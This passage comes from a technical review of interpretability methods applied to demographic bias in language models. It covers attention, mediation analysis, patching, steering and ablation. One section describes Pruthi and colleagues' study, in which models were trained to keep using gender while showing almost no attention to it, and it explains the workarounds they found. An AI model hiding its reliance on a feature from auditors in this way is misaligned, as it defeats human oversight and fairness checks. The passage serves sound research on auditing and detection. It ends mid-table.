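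Their first test compared the ranking of words by attention with two other rankings. One used gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to a small change in a word's vector, and the other used the change in output after deleting the word. They measured agreement with Kendall's $\tau$, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. For gradients on IMDb film reviews, $\tau$ was about 0.35, so the two rankings agreed on the order of roughly two thirds of the pairs. Across all the tasks, it averaged between 0.11 and 0.50.

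The second test changed the attention weights and left the rest of the network alone. In one negative review, the word "waste" received much of the attention. Jain and Wallace found a very different set of weights, concentrated on "was", that gave the same prediction. Shuffling the weights at random changed the output for this review by a median of only 0.006. One exception was hospital records of patients with diabetes, where shuffling often changed the prediction a great deal, probably because a single word such as "diabetic" is enough to determine the answer.

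Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that the network would never have produced these alternative weights, because Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the parameters that compute them. Jain and Wallace had also searched separately for each text. An average IMDb review has 179 tokens and the prediction is a single number, so it isn't surprising that many sets of weights give the same prediction. Even if a second explanation exists, the first may still be valid.

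Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests of their own:

- They fixed all the weights to be equal. On news topics this barely mattered, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy for which 1 is perfect) of 0.960 instead of 0.964. Attention can't explain much in a task that doesn't need it. On the diabetes records the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706.
- They trained the same network from eight random starting points to see how much the weights normally vary. For the negative diabetes cases they varied a lot, which makes the alternatives that Jain and Wallace found there less impressive.
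- They trained whole networks to make the same predictions as the original with attention weights as different as possible.
- They gave each set of weights to a simpler model that processes every word separately, without context.

The third test partly supported Jain and Wallace. On IMDb, one such adversarial network had very different attention and still scored 0.905, against 0.902 for the original. The fourth test gave these F1 scores:

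| Weights given to the simpler model | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for every word | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the adversarial network | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original network's attention weights were useful to a model that had no access to its hidden states, so they contain information about which words matter. The adversarial weights were much less useful, except on the anaemia dataset.

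The last row matters more for the low-attention view. With the adversarial weights, the recurrent network scored 0.905 on IMDb and the simpler model scored 0.700. The most likely reason is that the recurrent network's hidden states had already mixed in information from neighbouring words, so it could use a word such as "waste" while giving most of the weight to other words. This would also explain why Jain and Wallace could move attention from "waste" to "was" without changing the prediction.

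Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that the answer depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one, meaning one that matches how the network reached its prediction. An explanation of counterfactual fairness has to be faithful. If it relies on low attention, it also requires that words with low weights not matter. The debate mostly concerned the converse, and Wiegreffe and Pinter's defence shows that words with high weights tend to matter.

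*Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) describes another experiment from 2019, in which Serrano and Smith removed tokens and observed how quickly the decision flipped. Combining each attention weight with its gradient gave a better predictor of word importance than the weight alone. This makes sense because the gradient measures how far the output would move if the weight rose slightly, which depends on the value vector.

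### Models trained to hide their use of gender

The clearest evidence that a model can rely on a word while giving it almost no attention comes from Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*. They trained models to decide from a short biography whether someone was a surgeon or another kind of physician. They removed most of the female surgeons and male physicians from the data, which made gender a useful clue. Then they added a penalty to the training objective:

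$$\mathcal{R} = -\lambda \log\left(1 - \alpha^\top \mathbf{m}\right)$$

The vector $\mathbf{m}$ marks gender words such as "she" and "Mr." with a 1 and all others with a 0, so $\alpha^\top \mathbf{m}$ is the total attention on gender words. If this total is 0.5, the penalty is $0.69\lambda$, and if it is 0.01, the penalty is about $0.01\lambda$. The objective does not penalize the model for using gender in other ways.

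The table compares ordinary training with training under the penalty (at $\lambda = 1$). For BERT, which has 12 attention heads per layer, Pruthi and colleagues ran one version that penalised the average attention on gender words across heads and another that penalised the head with the most.

| Model | Accuracy without gender words | Ordinary accuracy | Ordinary attention on gender words | Accuracy with penalty | Attention with penalty |
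|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors only | 93.8% | 96.3% | 51.4% | 96.2% | 1.3% |
| Recurrent network | 93.3% | 96.4% | 50.3% | 96.7% | Under 0.01% |
| BERT, average head | 95.0% | 97.2% | 13.9% | 97.2% | Under 0.001% |
| BERT, highest head | 95.0% | 97.2% | 99.7% | 97.4% | Under 0.001% |

Attention on gender words nearly disappeared, but the models were still more accurate than they were without those words. The gap was only 2 to 3 points in this task because the rest of a biography also reveals the profession. It was much larger in a second task, where the models identified a person's gender and the researchers took the correct answers from the pronouns. BERT was right 72.8% of the time without pronouns and 99.9% of the time with pronouns that received almost no attention.

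The ordinary BERT results also show that averaging across heads can mislead. The average head gave 13.9% of its attention to gender words, but one head gave them 99.7%. This problem is worse in larger models. If one head out of 768 gives a name a weight of 0.9 and the others give it no weight, the average is about 0.001. Yet a few heads can produce most of an effect, as in the film classifier that Eshuijs and colleagues studied.

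Pruthi and colleagues found that the models got round the penalty in two ways, which match the two worked examples. After training, they set the attention on pronouns to exactly zero. The recurrent network still identified gender correctly more than 99% of the time, because its hidden states had already passed the information to neighbouring words. The model with only word vectors can't do this, and its accuracy fell to about 50%. It had instead lengthened the pronoun vectors to compensate for their tiny attention weights. The researchers don't show which method BERT used, and in other tasks they found that the workaround could depend on the random starting point.

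Three graduate students then looked at predictions with the most-attended words highlighted and judged whether gender had influenced each one. They answered yes for 66% of the ordinary recurrent network's predictions and none of the penalised network's. The group was very small, but they saw little in the penalised network's highlighted words to make them suspect that gender had played a part.

The experiment shows that low attention and high influence can occur together, not that they often do. One can object that nobody trains a language model to hide its use of names, though developers could do so by accident if they try to make a model fair by penalising its attention to identity words. When the researchers penalised attention to an entire film review, the recurrent network could not fully work around the penalty. Its accuracy fell from 76.9% to 61.0%, while BERT's hardly changed. But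 a name is much shorter than a review and easier to pass on through other tokens.

### The length of value vectors in an ordinary model

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measured value vectors in a BERT model that nobody had tried to manipulate. They ran it on 992 pairs of paragraphs from Wikipedia and compared each attention weight $\alpha$ with the length of the weighted vector, $\lVert \alpha f(x) \rVert$. The function

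$$f(x) = (xW^V + b^V)\,W^O$$

turns a token's hidden state $x$ into what the head would add at full weight, which is the $v$ of the earlier formulas.

The measure explained a puzzling finding about the separator, a special token that marks the end of a paragraph. Earlier researchers had found that BERT's heads gave the separator very large weights, but that changing those weights hardly affected the output. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the separator's vectors tended to be shorter where its weights were larger, with a rank correlation of −0.69. A head that attends heavily to the separator therefore collects little from it and does almost nothing.

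For ordinary words the correlation was close to zero (−0.06), so BERT doesn't systematically offset low weights with long vectors. The vectors in a typical head also varied by only about 22% around their average length. This supports the view that low attention means low influence, since weights are usually a fair guide to how much an ordinary word contributes to a head's output.

Even in the head with the most variation, vector lengths ranged only from 0.96 to 12.66, a ratio of about 13, whereas the first worked example assumed a ratio of 100. With a weight of 0.01, the longest vector in that head would contribute as much as the shortest one with a weight of 0.13. A name with a very low weight could therefore contribute more than some words with much higher weights, but not more than a word that received half of the attention.

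Rarer words also had longer vectors (rank correlation 0.75), but rarity had almost no relation to attention weight (0.06). If the same holds for names, a rare name may contribute more than a common one with the same attention weight. Comparing attention weights would then miss this difference, which would come from rarity and not necessarily from race or gender.

Length is still an incomplete measure, because a long vector may not move the margin at all and two long vectors can cancel. Eshuijs and colleagues avoid this by measuring only the effect on the margin. Both measures describe what a head collects from a position, which in later layers may hold information from several words.

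### Attention as a tool for fairness

In a sufficiently simple model, lowering attention to a word does remove its influence. Mehrabi, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Attributing Fair Decisions with Attention Interventions*, built a classifier with a single attention layer directly over the words, so no earlier layer could pass information between them. They trained it to tell nurses from dentists on the basis of their biographies. The table shows the difference between men and women in the share of people whose profession the model identified correctly:

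| Method | Gap for dentists | Gap for nurses | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.047 | 0.191 | 95.8% |
| Gender words masked before training | 0.038 | 0.062 | 94.6% |
| Attention to gender words lowered after training | 0.020 | 0.025 | 95.1% |

Lowering attention to gender words worked better than masking them and training from scratch, plausibly because a model trained without them learns to rely more on other words that correlate with gender.

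This kind of indirect bias is a separate problem from the two workarounds. Mehrabi and colleagues demonstrated it with artificial data in which a second feature matched the protected attribute 90% of the time and also helped predict the answer. Setting the attention on the protected attribute to zero made little difference to the model's bias, while doing the same to the second feature sharply reduced both bias and accuracy. Given how the data were built, a model that used the second feature as its answer would give a positive answer to 90% of one group and 10% of the other.

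Swapping identity words can miss a model's reliance on a proxy. For example, a hate speech classifier that has learned not to rely on "Muslim" might rely on "Quran" instead, and replacing "Muslim" with "Christian" while leaving "Quran" in place would not reveal this. Low attention to "Muslim" would then correctly indicate that the word has little influence, but the model could still treat comments about Muslims differently.

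### Attention and other attribution methods in newer models

Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, compared 14 ways of scoring how much each word contributes to a prediction. Several used attention, others used gradients, and others deleted words. They applied them to hate speech detectors, including BERT and a 2025 language model, Qwen3-4B. To measure unfairness for a single text $x$, they calculated

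$$\text{IU}(x) = \left| f(x) - \frac{1}{|G|-1}\sum_{g' \neq g} f\left(x^{(g')}\right) \right|$$

where $f$ is the probability of the answer that the model gave for $x$, $G$ is the set of groups, $g$ is the group that the text mentions, and $x^{(g')}$ is the same text with the identity words of group $g'$. They then checked whether texts with high scores on the identity word were also the texts with high unfairness.

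Attention gave some indication of which predictions were unfair, but deleting the identity word was a better indicator for BERT, and the length of that word's gradient was a better one for Qwen3. When Wang and colleagues split 4,000 of Qwen3's predictions into halves by one gradient score, the average unfairness was 5.02 percentage points in the upper half and 0.09 in the lower half. A low gradient score was good evidence of low influence in this model. But as with gSMILE's scores, a low score is nearly a restatement of the invariance and doesn't explain it.

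Comparisons between models were much less reliable. Wang and colleagues averaged each method's scores for every model and tried to use the averages to identify the fairest model. No method consistently did as well as measuring unfairness directly on a small set of examples, and the scores were worse than a random ranking at finding the single fairest model. This result suggests that average attention can't be used to distinguish invariant models from biased ones, although the low-attention view predicts that invariant models attend less to the attribute.

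Wang and colleagues also trained models to reduce their scores on identity words, much as Pruthi and colleagues had done with attention. In BERT, penalising attention reduced several kinds of bias. The researchers selected their models differently, which may explain why the two results seem to conflict. Pruthi and colleagues used a task where gender was useful by design. Among the models with accuracy within 2% of the original, they kept the one that paid the least attention to gender words. Wang and colleagues chose the strength of the penalty by how well it balanced accuracy and fairness. A model penalised for attending to a word can either stop using the word or use it by another route, and selecting for fairness favours models that stop using it.

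After this training, attention became a much worse guide to the remaining bias, especially in models that Wang and colleagues had trained with an attention penalty. Deleting words and most measures of gradient length still worked. If auditors know that a model was trained to attend less to identity words, they therefore have particular reason not to rely on its attention maps.

### What attention maps can establish

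An attention map can prove that a name has no influence only if every later token gives it a weight of exactly zero in every head and layer, because the name then has no way to reach the answer. Softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero unless someone blocks the link, so this doesn't happen in normal use.

An attention map can also show that a model distinguishes two sets of names. If a head consistently gives more weight to Black-associated names than to White-associated ones in otherwise identical prompts, some difference between the lists, not necessarily race, must have affected the queries or keys. If the weights are equal, the model may still distinguish the two sets.

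Establishing influence takes more evidence than attention weights. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025), which predicts the laws that apply to a legal case, uses attention to find the important sentences, then removes those with the highest scores to see whether the prediction changes. This is a sensible check on high attention. For low attention to a name, the equivalent check is swapping the name. In an invariant pair, the swap is already known to leave the output unchanged, but the low attention weight may not be the reason.

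A more informative analysis of Gemma's mortgage decisions would measure how far each head moves the margin, rather than its attention weights. It would include both the head's effect through the name itself and its effect through tokens that had attended to the name earlier. Small differences between the two names in every head would support the low-attention view. If some heads instead moved the margin strongly in favour of one name and others moved it just as strongly in favour of the other, the model would be suppressing the name's effect, even if its average attention to the name was close to zero.

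## Whether changing activations reveals what the model normally uses

Researchers measure how far a head moves the margin by changing what the head does. This shows that the head can affect the answer under the conditions of the experiment. An explanation of Gemma's equal mortgage decisions also has to establish what the head does when nobody intervenes, which is sometimes different.

### Total, direct and indirect effects

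Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis*, brought the basic method from statistics to language models. In a standard example from statistics, a drug acts on a disease directly and also has a side effect that leads patients to take aspirin, which affects the disease too. In a language model, an attention head or a neuron (one entry of an internal vector) takes the place of the aspirin.

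They measured gender bias in GPT-2 by a ratio,

$$y(u) = \frac{p(\text{anti-stereotypical word} \mid u)}{p(\text{stereotypical word} \mid u)}$$

where $u$ is the prompt. After "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gave "he" a probability of about 0.03 and "she" about 0.22, so $y$ was 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised it to 13.1. The total effect of this edit is the proportional change, $13.1/0.14 - 1 \approx 92.6$.

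To find out how much of the effect goes through a component $z$, one can change the word and the component separately:

$$\text{TE} = \frac{y_{\text{man}}}{y_{\text{nurse}}} - 1, \qquad \text{NDE} = \frac{y_{\text{man},\, z(\text{nurse})}}{y_{\text{nurse}}} - 1, \qquad \text{NIE} = \frac{y_{\text{nurse},\, z(\text{man})}}{y_{\text{nurse}}} - 1$$

The natural direct effect (NDE) is the effect on the model's output of changing the word while holding the component at its original value. The natural indirect effect (NIE) is the effect of keeping the word but giving the component the value it would have had if the word had changed, as in activation patching. Vig and colleagues averaged each effect over many prompts.

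The attention experiments used sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". The continuation "was caring" links "she" to the nurse, while "was screaming" links it to the farmer. Changing the attention of 10 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads had as large an effect as changing all of them, and the first six heads selected were in layers 4 and 5. In sentences about professions, changing 4% of the neurons was enough to match the effect of changing all of them. Most of these neurons were in the embedding and first hidden layer. This is less surprising because the intervention was at the profession word, and the early layers mainly represent the word itself.

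For the heads with the largest indirect effects, the direct and indirect effects added up to roughly the total effect. Vig and colleagues found this surprising in a model with so many nonlinear steps. If the same is true of an invariant pair, where the total effect is zero, the direct and indirect effects must roughly cancel.

### Two paths that cancel

Suppose changing the applicant's name adds 0.3 to the margin through component A and subtracts 0.3 through component B. The margin stays the same, although both components carry information about the name. The result of an intervention depends on whether B responds to the name itself or responds to A's output and cancels whatever A adds.

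| Intervention | Change in margin if B reads the name | Change in margin if B reads A |
|---|---|---|
| Change the name | 0 | 0 |
| Patch A only | +0.3 | 0 |
| Patch B only | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Change the name but hold B fixed | +0.3 | +0.3 |

If B reads A, patching A has no effect, because B adjusts and cancels the change. A researcher who patched only A would wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use it. Changing the name while holding B fixed reveals the cancellation in both cases. The resulting change in output is the direct effect in the formula above, with B as the component $z$.

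If the model doesn't use the information, none of these interventions changes the margin, so mediation analysis can separate unused from suppressed information when a probe can't. But researchers have to measure the change in the margin itself. Many studies instead report the share of the total effect that passes through a component, which is undefined for an invariant pair because the total effect is zero.

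More components mean more combinations to test. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* calculates that in one class of simplified models with two sites, patching one site at a time misses 30% of the dimensions along which the models can differ. With five sites, it misses 71.4%.

### How large a push is

Steering usually makes much larger changes than patching. In the mortgage study, Tripathy and Buckmann steered Gemma with the average difference between the two sets of names, a vector about 1% as long as the hidden state, multiplied by up to 40. At full strength, the added vector is about 40% as long as the hidden state. If the two are at right angles, adding it turns the hidden state by about 22 degrees, compared with about 0.6 degrees for the original difference.

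The push changed decisions, but this doesn't show that the natural difference does. Suppose an approval has a margin of 2, and a push of 40 times the natural difference is just enough to reduce it to zero. If the effect is proportional to the push, the natural difference changes the margin by 0.05, which would rarely change a decision. The model would then be nearly invariant because it makes little use of the name, with no need for suppression. Or a suppressing component might cancel small pushes completely but large ones only partly. Measuring the margin for pushes between 0 and 2 times the natural difference would help to separate these possibilities, but the smallest push in the study was 5 times the natural difference.

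Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offer a scale for comparing interventions. On their scale, an activation has a dose $\lambda$ of +1 in the ordinary run, −1 when it takes the value from the opposite prompt, and 0 halfway between. Adding $k$ times the natural difference therefore gives

$$\lambda = 1 - 2k$$

Ahmad and colleagues tested doses down to −7. The responses they measured were close to linear between −1 and +1 but levelled off below −1, so they don't claim that the linear relationship continues there. The mortgage study's pushes of 5 and 40 correspond only roughly to doses of −9 and −79, because Ahmad and colleagues define the scale for single directions and individual pairs, whereas the mortgage study added an average difference to the whole hidden state.

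### Controls of the same length

Adding a vector 40% as long as the hidden state might change decisions simply by disrupting the computation. To rule this out, researchers need control vectors of the same length, but the study's placebo vectors, from names within one racial group, were shorter. Multiplying a placebo vector $v$ by $\lVert \mu^\ell \rVert / \lVert v \rVert$ would make it as long as the difference vector $\mu^\ell$.

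The study includes one comparison between vectors of equal length. Steering towards the White-associated average used the same vector with its sign reversed, and it overturned few approvals of applicants with Black-associated names. If disruption alone turned approvals into denials, the reversed vector should have done so too. The direction therefore seems to matter, but it remains unknown how many other vectors of the same length would have lowered the margin as much.

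The late-layer vectors the study injected at layer 24 need the same control, since they were longer than layer 24's own vector. A fair test would scale every injected vector to the same length and also inject placebo vectors from layer 46. If the placebo vectors overturned as many approvals, the result would reflect layer 24's sensitivity to late-layer vectors in general.

### Less difference inside, more difference outside

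Steering can also remove a direction rather than add one. Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Fair on the Surface?* as part of FairGap, a benchmark for models that recommend books, films and games. Each prompt lists what a user has liked and adds a sentence such as "The user is a woman" or "The user is a man", and the model recommends ten titles. The benchmark covers gender, age and race in six open models.

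The output shift compares the two lists of recommendations. If $A_d$ is the share of titles that the top $d$ places of the two lists have in common, then

$$d_{\text{out}} = 1 - \frac{\sum_{d=1}^{10} 0.9^{\,d-1} A_d}{\sum_{d=1}^{10} 0.9^{\,d-1}}$$

Identical lists score 0 and lists with no title in common score 1. Lists that agree on the first five titles, in order, and on nothing else score about 0.13. (The formula in the paper lacks the denominator, which would give identical lists a score of 0.35. The paper treats them as 0 and reports scores as low as 0.07, so the calculation presumably included it.)

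The internal shift compares the hidden states at the last token of the prompt at four depths:

$$d_{\text{in}} = \sum_{\ell} w_\ell \left(1 - \cos(h_\ell, h'_\ell)\right)$$

The weights $w_\ell$ add up to 1 and are larger at depths where a probe can identify the attribute more accurately.

If internal differences drove the differences in recommendations, users with a large internal shift should also have a large output shift. The rank correlation between the two shifts ranged from −0.15 to 0.38 across the 54 combinations of model, domain and attribute, and exceeded 0.22 in only ten. Lu and colleagues conclude that recommendations can stay stable despite large internal changes. They sort users into four groups by whether each shift is high or low, and emphasise the group with a high internal shift and a low output shift.

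That group is about as large as it would be if the two measures were unrelated. For one model, it contained 23.4% of users when both measures were split at the median, compared with 25% expected by chance. With the cut-off at the top quarter, it contained 18.4%, compared with 18.75% expected by chance. The correlation also depends on where one reads the hidden state. For gender in the same model, it was −0.24 at the words that state the user's gender, 0.06 at the last token and 0.18 averaged over the prompt. A weak correlation might therefore mean that the internal measure picks up differences that do not affect recommendations.

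Most of the outputs weren't invariant to begin with. The average output shift for each combination of domain and attribute was between 0.41 and 0.84. Lu and colleagues didn't compare these shifts with a paraphrase baseline, and a list of ten titles may be very sensitive to wording, because each title the model writes influences the next. Different ways of stating the user's age gave shifts from 0.47 to 0.64 in one model. It is therefore unclear how much of the shift is due to the attribute.

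For the steering experiment, they took the average difference between the hidden states for women and men, rescaled it to length 1 to get $\hat v$, and removed that direction in the five layers where the two groups differed most:

$$\tilde h = h - (h \cdot \hat v)\,\hat v$$

| Model and domain | Internal shift before | Internal shift after | Output shift before | Output shift after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
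| Qwen2.5-7B, books | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 0.381 | 0.588 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, films | 0.0068 | 0.0009 | 0.400 | 0.499 |
| Qwen3-32B, films | 0.0011 | 0.0001 | 0.359 | 0.764 |

In Qwen3-32B, the internal shift fell nearly eightfold while the output shift more than doubled. Only these three rows are measured. The paper's summary table has six conditions, but the steering results for the other three are estimates that assume a similar internal reduction. The table also lists a reduction of about 5% in the output shift from better prompts. Even in the measured conditions, these prompt figures exactly match the paper's rule for estimates, a flat 5% reduction, so they are weak evidence that prompts help.

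The output shift may have risen because the removed direction had been counteracting another effect of gender, like component B in the example of cancelling paths. Or removing the direction may have damaged the model, making both lists more arbitrary and less similar to each other. Lu and colleagues set the component along the direction to zero. In Karvonen and Marks's hiring study, this method made some models stop giving valid answers, while moving the component to a midpoint reduced bias. Removing a random direction, and checking whether the recommendations still suited the users' tastes, would help to decide between the two explanations, but Lu and colleagues didn't run the random-direction control.

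In any case, the experiment shows that a smaller internal difference doesn't guarantee a smaller difference in the output.

### Steering where little of the bias arises

Anderson and colleagues combine mediation analysis with steering in one framework. They tested it on TabPFN, a transformer for tabular data rather than a language model, with race as the protected attribute. The two tasks were predicting urinary infections in young children and predicting whether defendants would reoffend.

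To locate the effect of race, they disabled each of the 12 layers in turn and calculated

$$r^{(\ell)} = 1 - \frac{\text{average change in prediction with layer } \ell \text{ disabled}}{\text{average change in prediction in the full model}}$$

where the change is the one that results from changing race. Layer 10 had the highest score, but it was only 1.6%, so disabling it left almost all of the bias in place. Steering at layer 10 nonetheless reduced the effect of race significantly in seven of eight tests, by 0.018 to 0.154 in predicted probability. In the eighth, the effect increased by 0.165.

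Anderson and colleagues suggest that layer 10 holds a representation of race that different tasks share, since a vector from one task usually also worked on the other. But the contrast between the two measurements shows that steering can work well at a site that accounts for very little of the model's normal bias. The reductions may also occur simply because both predictions approach 0 or 1, where probabilities respond less to any difference. This could happen even if both members of a pair receive the same push, which leaves the difference between their hidden states at that layer unchanged. The paper describes no comparison with a random vector, which would test this explanation.

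### Removing a stereotype without removing recognition

A model might represent race or gender without using it for a given decision. Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, tested whether Gemma-2-9B's ability to recognise a group can be separated from its use of that information. They asked the model to match names with a race or gender, which requires recognising the group, and to match professions with a race or gender, which has no right answer and brings out stereotypes. They also asked it to match professions with education levels.

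They used sparse autoencoders to split the hidden states into features and scored each feature $f$ by its effect on the answer $y$,

$$\text{IE}(f) = \log p(y \mid f) - \log p(y \mid f = 0)$$

which they approximated with gradients. They also scored features by how closely their activity correlated with each demographic group. They then set the top 100 features in each layer to zero. The bias measure was the KL divergence between the model's answers and an even split across groups or, for education, between its answers and US labour statistics.

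| Bias | Features removed | Change in bias | Change in name accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender and profession | Largest effect on answers about names | −6.1% | +0.8% |
| Race and profession | Largest effect on answers about names | −34.2% | −2.1% |
| Race and profession | Most correlated with race in the profession task | Little improvement | −14.5% |

The race result in the second row is the most useful for explaining invariance. The stereotype weakened by a third while the model could still identify the race associated with a name, so the stereotype and the ability to identify race don't depend entirely on the same features. A damaged model that guessed at random would also give answers closer to an even split, but the high accuracy on names is evidence against general damage. The gender result is much weaker, since the results for most professions didn't change.

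Shan and Mueller's results do not fully support their conclusion that stereotypes and recognition are mechanistically independent. They themselves describe race bias as deeply entangled with recognition. Removing only the features that both methods selected could increase race bias by more than 95%.

In the education task, removing the features with the largest effect increased the bias by 75.5%, because the model began to answer "Bachelor's degree" for almost every profession. Removing correlated features instead reduced the bias by about 31%. An ablation shows what the rest of the model does without a feature, which here was to give a common answer. If a lending model similarly defaulted to denial, an ablation could create equal treatment unrelated to the feature's normal role.

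### Components that change and serve other tasks

Even when researchers find the components behind a bias, the finding may apply only to one sentence pattern or one version of a model. In *Dissecting Bias in LLMs*, Chandna, Bashir and Sen (2025) studied edges, the connections that carry one component's output to another, in GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Large and Llama-2. They used prompts such as "Afghan people are so" and measured whether the likely next words were positive or negative. Other prompts tested gender bias about professions. To score each edge, they estimated how much the bias measure would change if that edge carried activations from a neutral prompt.

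The most important edges for nationality and gender barely overlapped. Adding "As expected," to the start of the nationality prompt also produced a largely different set of edges. Fine-tuning changed the important edges too, even when the training text was Shakespeare, which was unrelated to the prompts and not meant to change the bias. The same behaviour can therefore depend on different components before and after training. Some of the change may come from noise in the approximate scores. Measuring the overlap between two random samples of the same prompts would show how much.

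The edges also affected other tasks. When Chandna and colleagues replaced the activations on the top 400 edges in GPT-2 Small, bias on the basic nationality prompt fell by 36%, but performance fell by 23% at judging whether sentences are grammatical and by 20% at recognising names of people and places. In Llama-2, bias on the longer nationality prompt fell by 35% with almost no loss on either task. Ablation can therefore reduce bias with little effect on these other abilities, but the drop in bias can also come partly from a general loss of language ability.

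### Self-repair after an ablation

Removing a component may also have too little effect. When researchers disable an attention head, other parts of the model often make up for some of the loss, which they call self-repair. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, a 2025 paper on how fine-tuning changes a model's components, gives a simple way to measure it:

$$\Delta\text{logit} \approx -\text{DE}_{\text{head}} + \text{self-repair}$$

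If a head contributes 1.0 to the difference between two answers, and disabling it reduces that difference by only 0.4, the remaining 0.6 is self-repair. Self-repair can be substantial. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) found that disabling ten heads in GPT-2 XL led to 0.97 logits of repair, of which 0.51 came from heads and perceptrons with no special suppressing role.

Backup components are easy to miss. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) studied a task in which GPT-2 Small has to identify who received something. Earlier researchers had found three main heads and eight backups. Ranking heads by the effect of disabling each one alone placed a backup head above another head only 60% of the time, barely better than chance. Ranking them by how much their importance grew after the three main heads were disabled raised this to 94%.

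Backup components complicate both halves of a test for suppression. If researchers disable the component that carries the name's effect, backups may take over and make that component look unimportant. If they disable the suppressing component, another may suppress the name's effect instead, and the two answers will stay equal. An ablation that leaves an invariant pair unchanged is therefore weak evidence against suppression unless it also disables possible backups.

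Ahmad and colleagues argue that much of what looks like repair was there all along. They asked four models whether statements were true or false and found one or two neurons in each that carried just over half of the effect on the answer. They changed these neurons by measured amounts and recorded the contribution $E_r$ of other directions later in the model:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

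The constant $\text{own}_r$ is the part that doesn't depend on the main neurons, and $\gamma_r$ is the strength of the response to them. If $\gamma_r$ is negative, the direction is a counterweight, which opposes the main signal in proportion to that signal's strength. Of 81 directions, 68 had a reliable slope $\gamma_r$, and 52 of those were counterweights. The responses were linear, whereas a component that switched on only after damage would stay flat and then rise. Weakening the main signal therefore also weakens the opposition to it, which looks like a repair.

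A counterweight works like component B when it reads A, so ordinary language models do contain cancelling paths of this kind. However, Ahmad and colleagues studied only true-or-false answers, and a counterweight that reduces a signal need not cancel it completely. The same responses also appeared in the base versions of the models, before instruction tuning, so finding a component that opposes a name's effect would not by itself show that safety training put it there.

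### Patches that open unused paths

Even a patch of natural size can mislead if it replaces only part of a hidden state. Suppose a hidden state has two entries, $(u, w)$. The entry $u$ is 0 for one name and 1 for the other, but later layers don't use it. The entry $w$ affects the decision but is 0 for both names. The hidden states are then $(0, 0)$ and $(1, 0)$, and both lead to the same decision.

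Now suppose a researcher patches only the direction halfway between the two entries, $d = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. This adds

$$\left((1,0) \cdot d\right) d = (0.5,\ 0.5)$$

to the first name's hidden state. The patch makes $w$ equal to 0.5, a value it never has for either name, and the decision may change. Replacing the whole hidden state gives $(1, 0)$ and changes nothing. Length matching wouldn't catch the problem, since the patch has a length of 0.71 and the natural difference has a length of 1.

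*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) describes a real example that Makelov and colleagues found. Patching one direction in a perceptron layer reduced the difference between two answers by 46.7%, but patching the entire layer increased it by 8%. Wu and colleagues replied that such effects can still be meaningful. According to *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025), Makelov and colleagues recommend avoiding these effects by patching at bottlenecks, especially the hidden states that pass from layer to layer.

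Invariant pairs make the problem harder, because cancelling paths produce the same pattern, in which replacing the whole hidden state changes nothing but replacing part of it changes the margin. One way to tell the two cases apart is to check which values the patch creates. With cancelling paths, the part that moves the margin already differs between the two names in ordinary runs, and the patch gives it a value it normally takes for one of them. If the patch works only by giving some component a value that neither name produces, it shows something the model can do, but not why the model treats the two names alike.

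## Gender, race and culture compared, and cases where answers should differ

Researchers usually look for a mechanism in one attribute at a time, but an explanation that works for gender may fail for race or culture because these attributes appear in text in different ways. In English, a few recurring words such as "she" or "Mr" usually show a person's gender. A model more often has to infer race from a name, a neighbourhood or a college, and it can misinterpret even an explicit word, as when aligned Llama models processed "black" as a colour rather than a race. Culture can show in almost anything a person writes about. A mechanism that blocks one attribute may therefore have nothing to act on for another.

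### Gender and race in clinical text

The most direct comparison of gender and race is *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked open models to describe an invented patient with a given disease. Of the patients OLMo-7B described, 94% of those with multiple sclerosis and 98% of those with sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, were female. In US studies, the shares are about 76% and 64%.

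To find where the model represents the patient's gender, they took the output of one layer's perceptron at the word "Male" in "The patient is Male" and patched it into one token of the request for a patient description. If $p$ and $p^*$ are the probabilities that the model writes "Male" before and after the patch, the rewrite score measures how much of the possible increase the patch achieves:

$$\text{score} = \frac{p^* - p}{1 - p}$$

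For example, if the patch raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.55, the score is 0.5. In OLMo-7B, the highest scores came from layer 18, at the last token of the disease's name. The unscaled patch had little effect there, but when Ahsan and colleagues multiplied it by two or more, every patient became male. The rest of the description stayed much the same, and the text remained about as fluent.

The activation for "prostate", taken from a request about prostate cancer, had the same effect, although that request never mentions men. When scaled up enough, it also worked in sentences outside medicine, where Ahsan and colleagues used it to change "she" to "he" in 25 of 26 sentences about people such as nurses and secretaries.

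Race was harder to change than gender. Several tokens mattered, in an early layer as well as in the middle ones, and patching one layer usually had a limited effect. Patching a block of neighbouring layers worked much better. The table shows, for three other models, the share of descriptions that had the intended gender or race after patching. The gender figures are for multiple sclerosis. The race figures are averages over three target races, for hepatitis B or, in Gemma, sarcoidosis.

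| Model | Gender, one layer | Gender, one layer, scaled | Race, one layer | Race, one layer, scaled | Race, several layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
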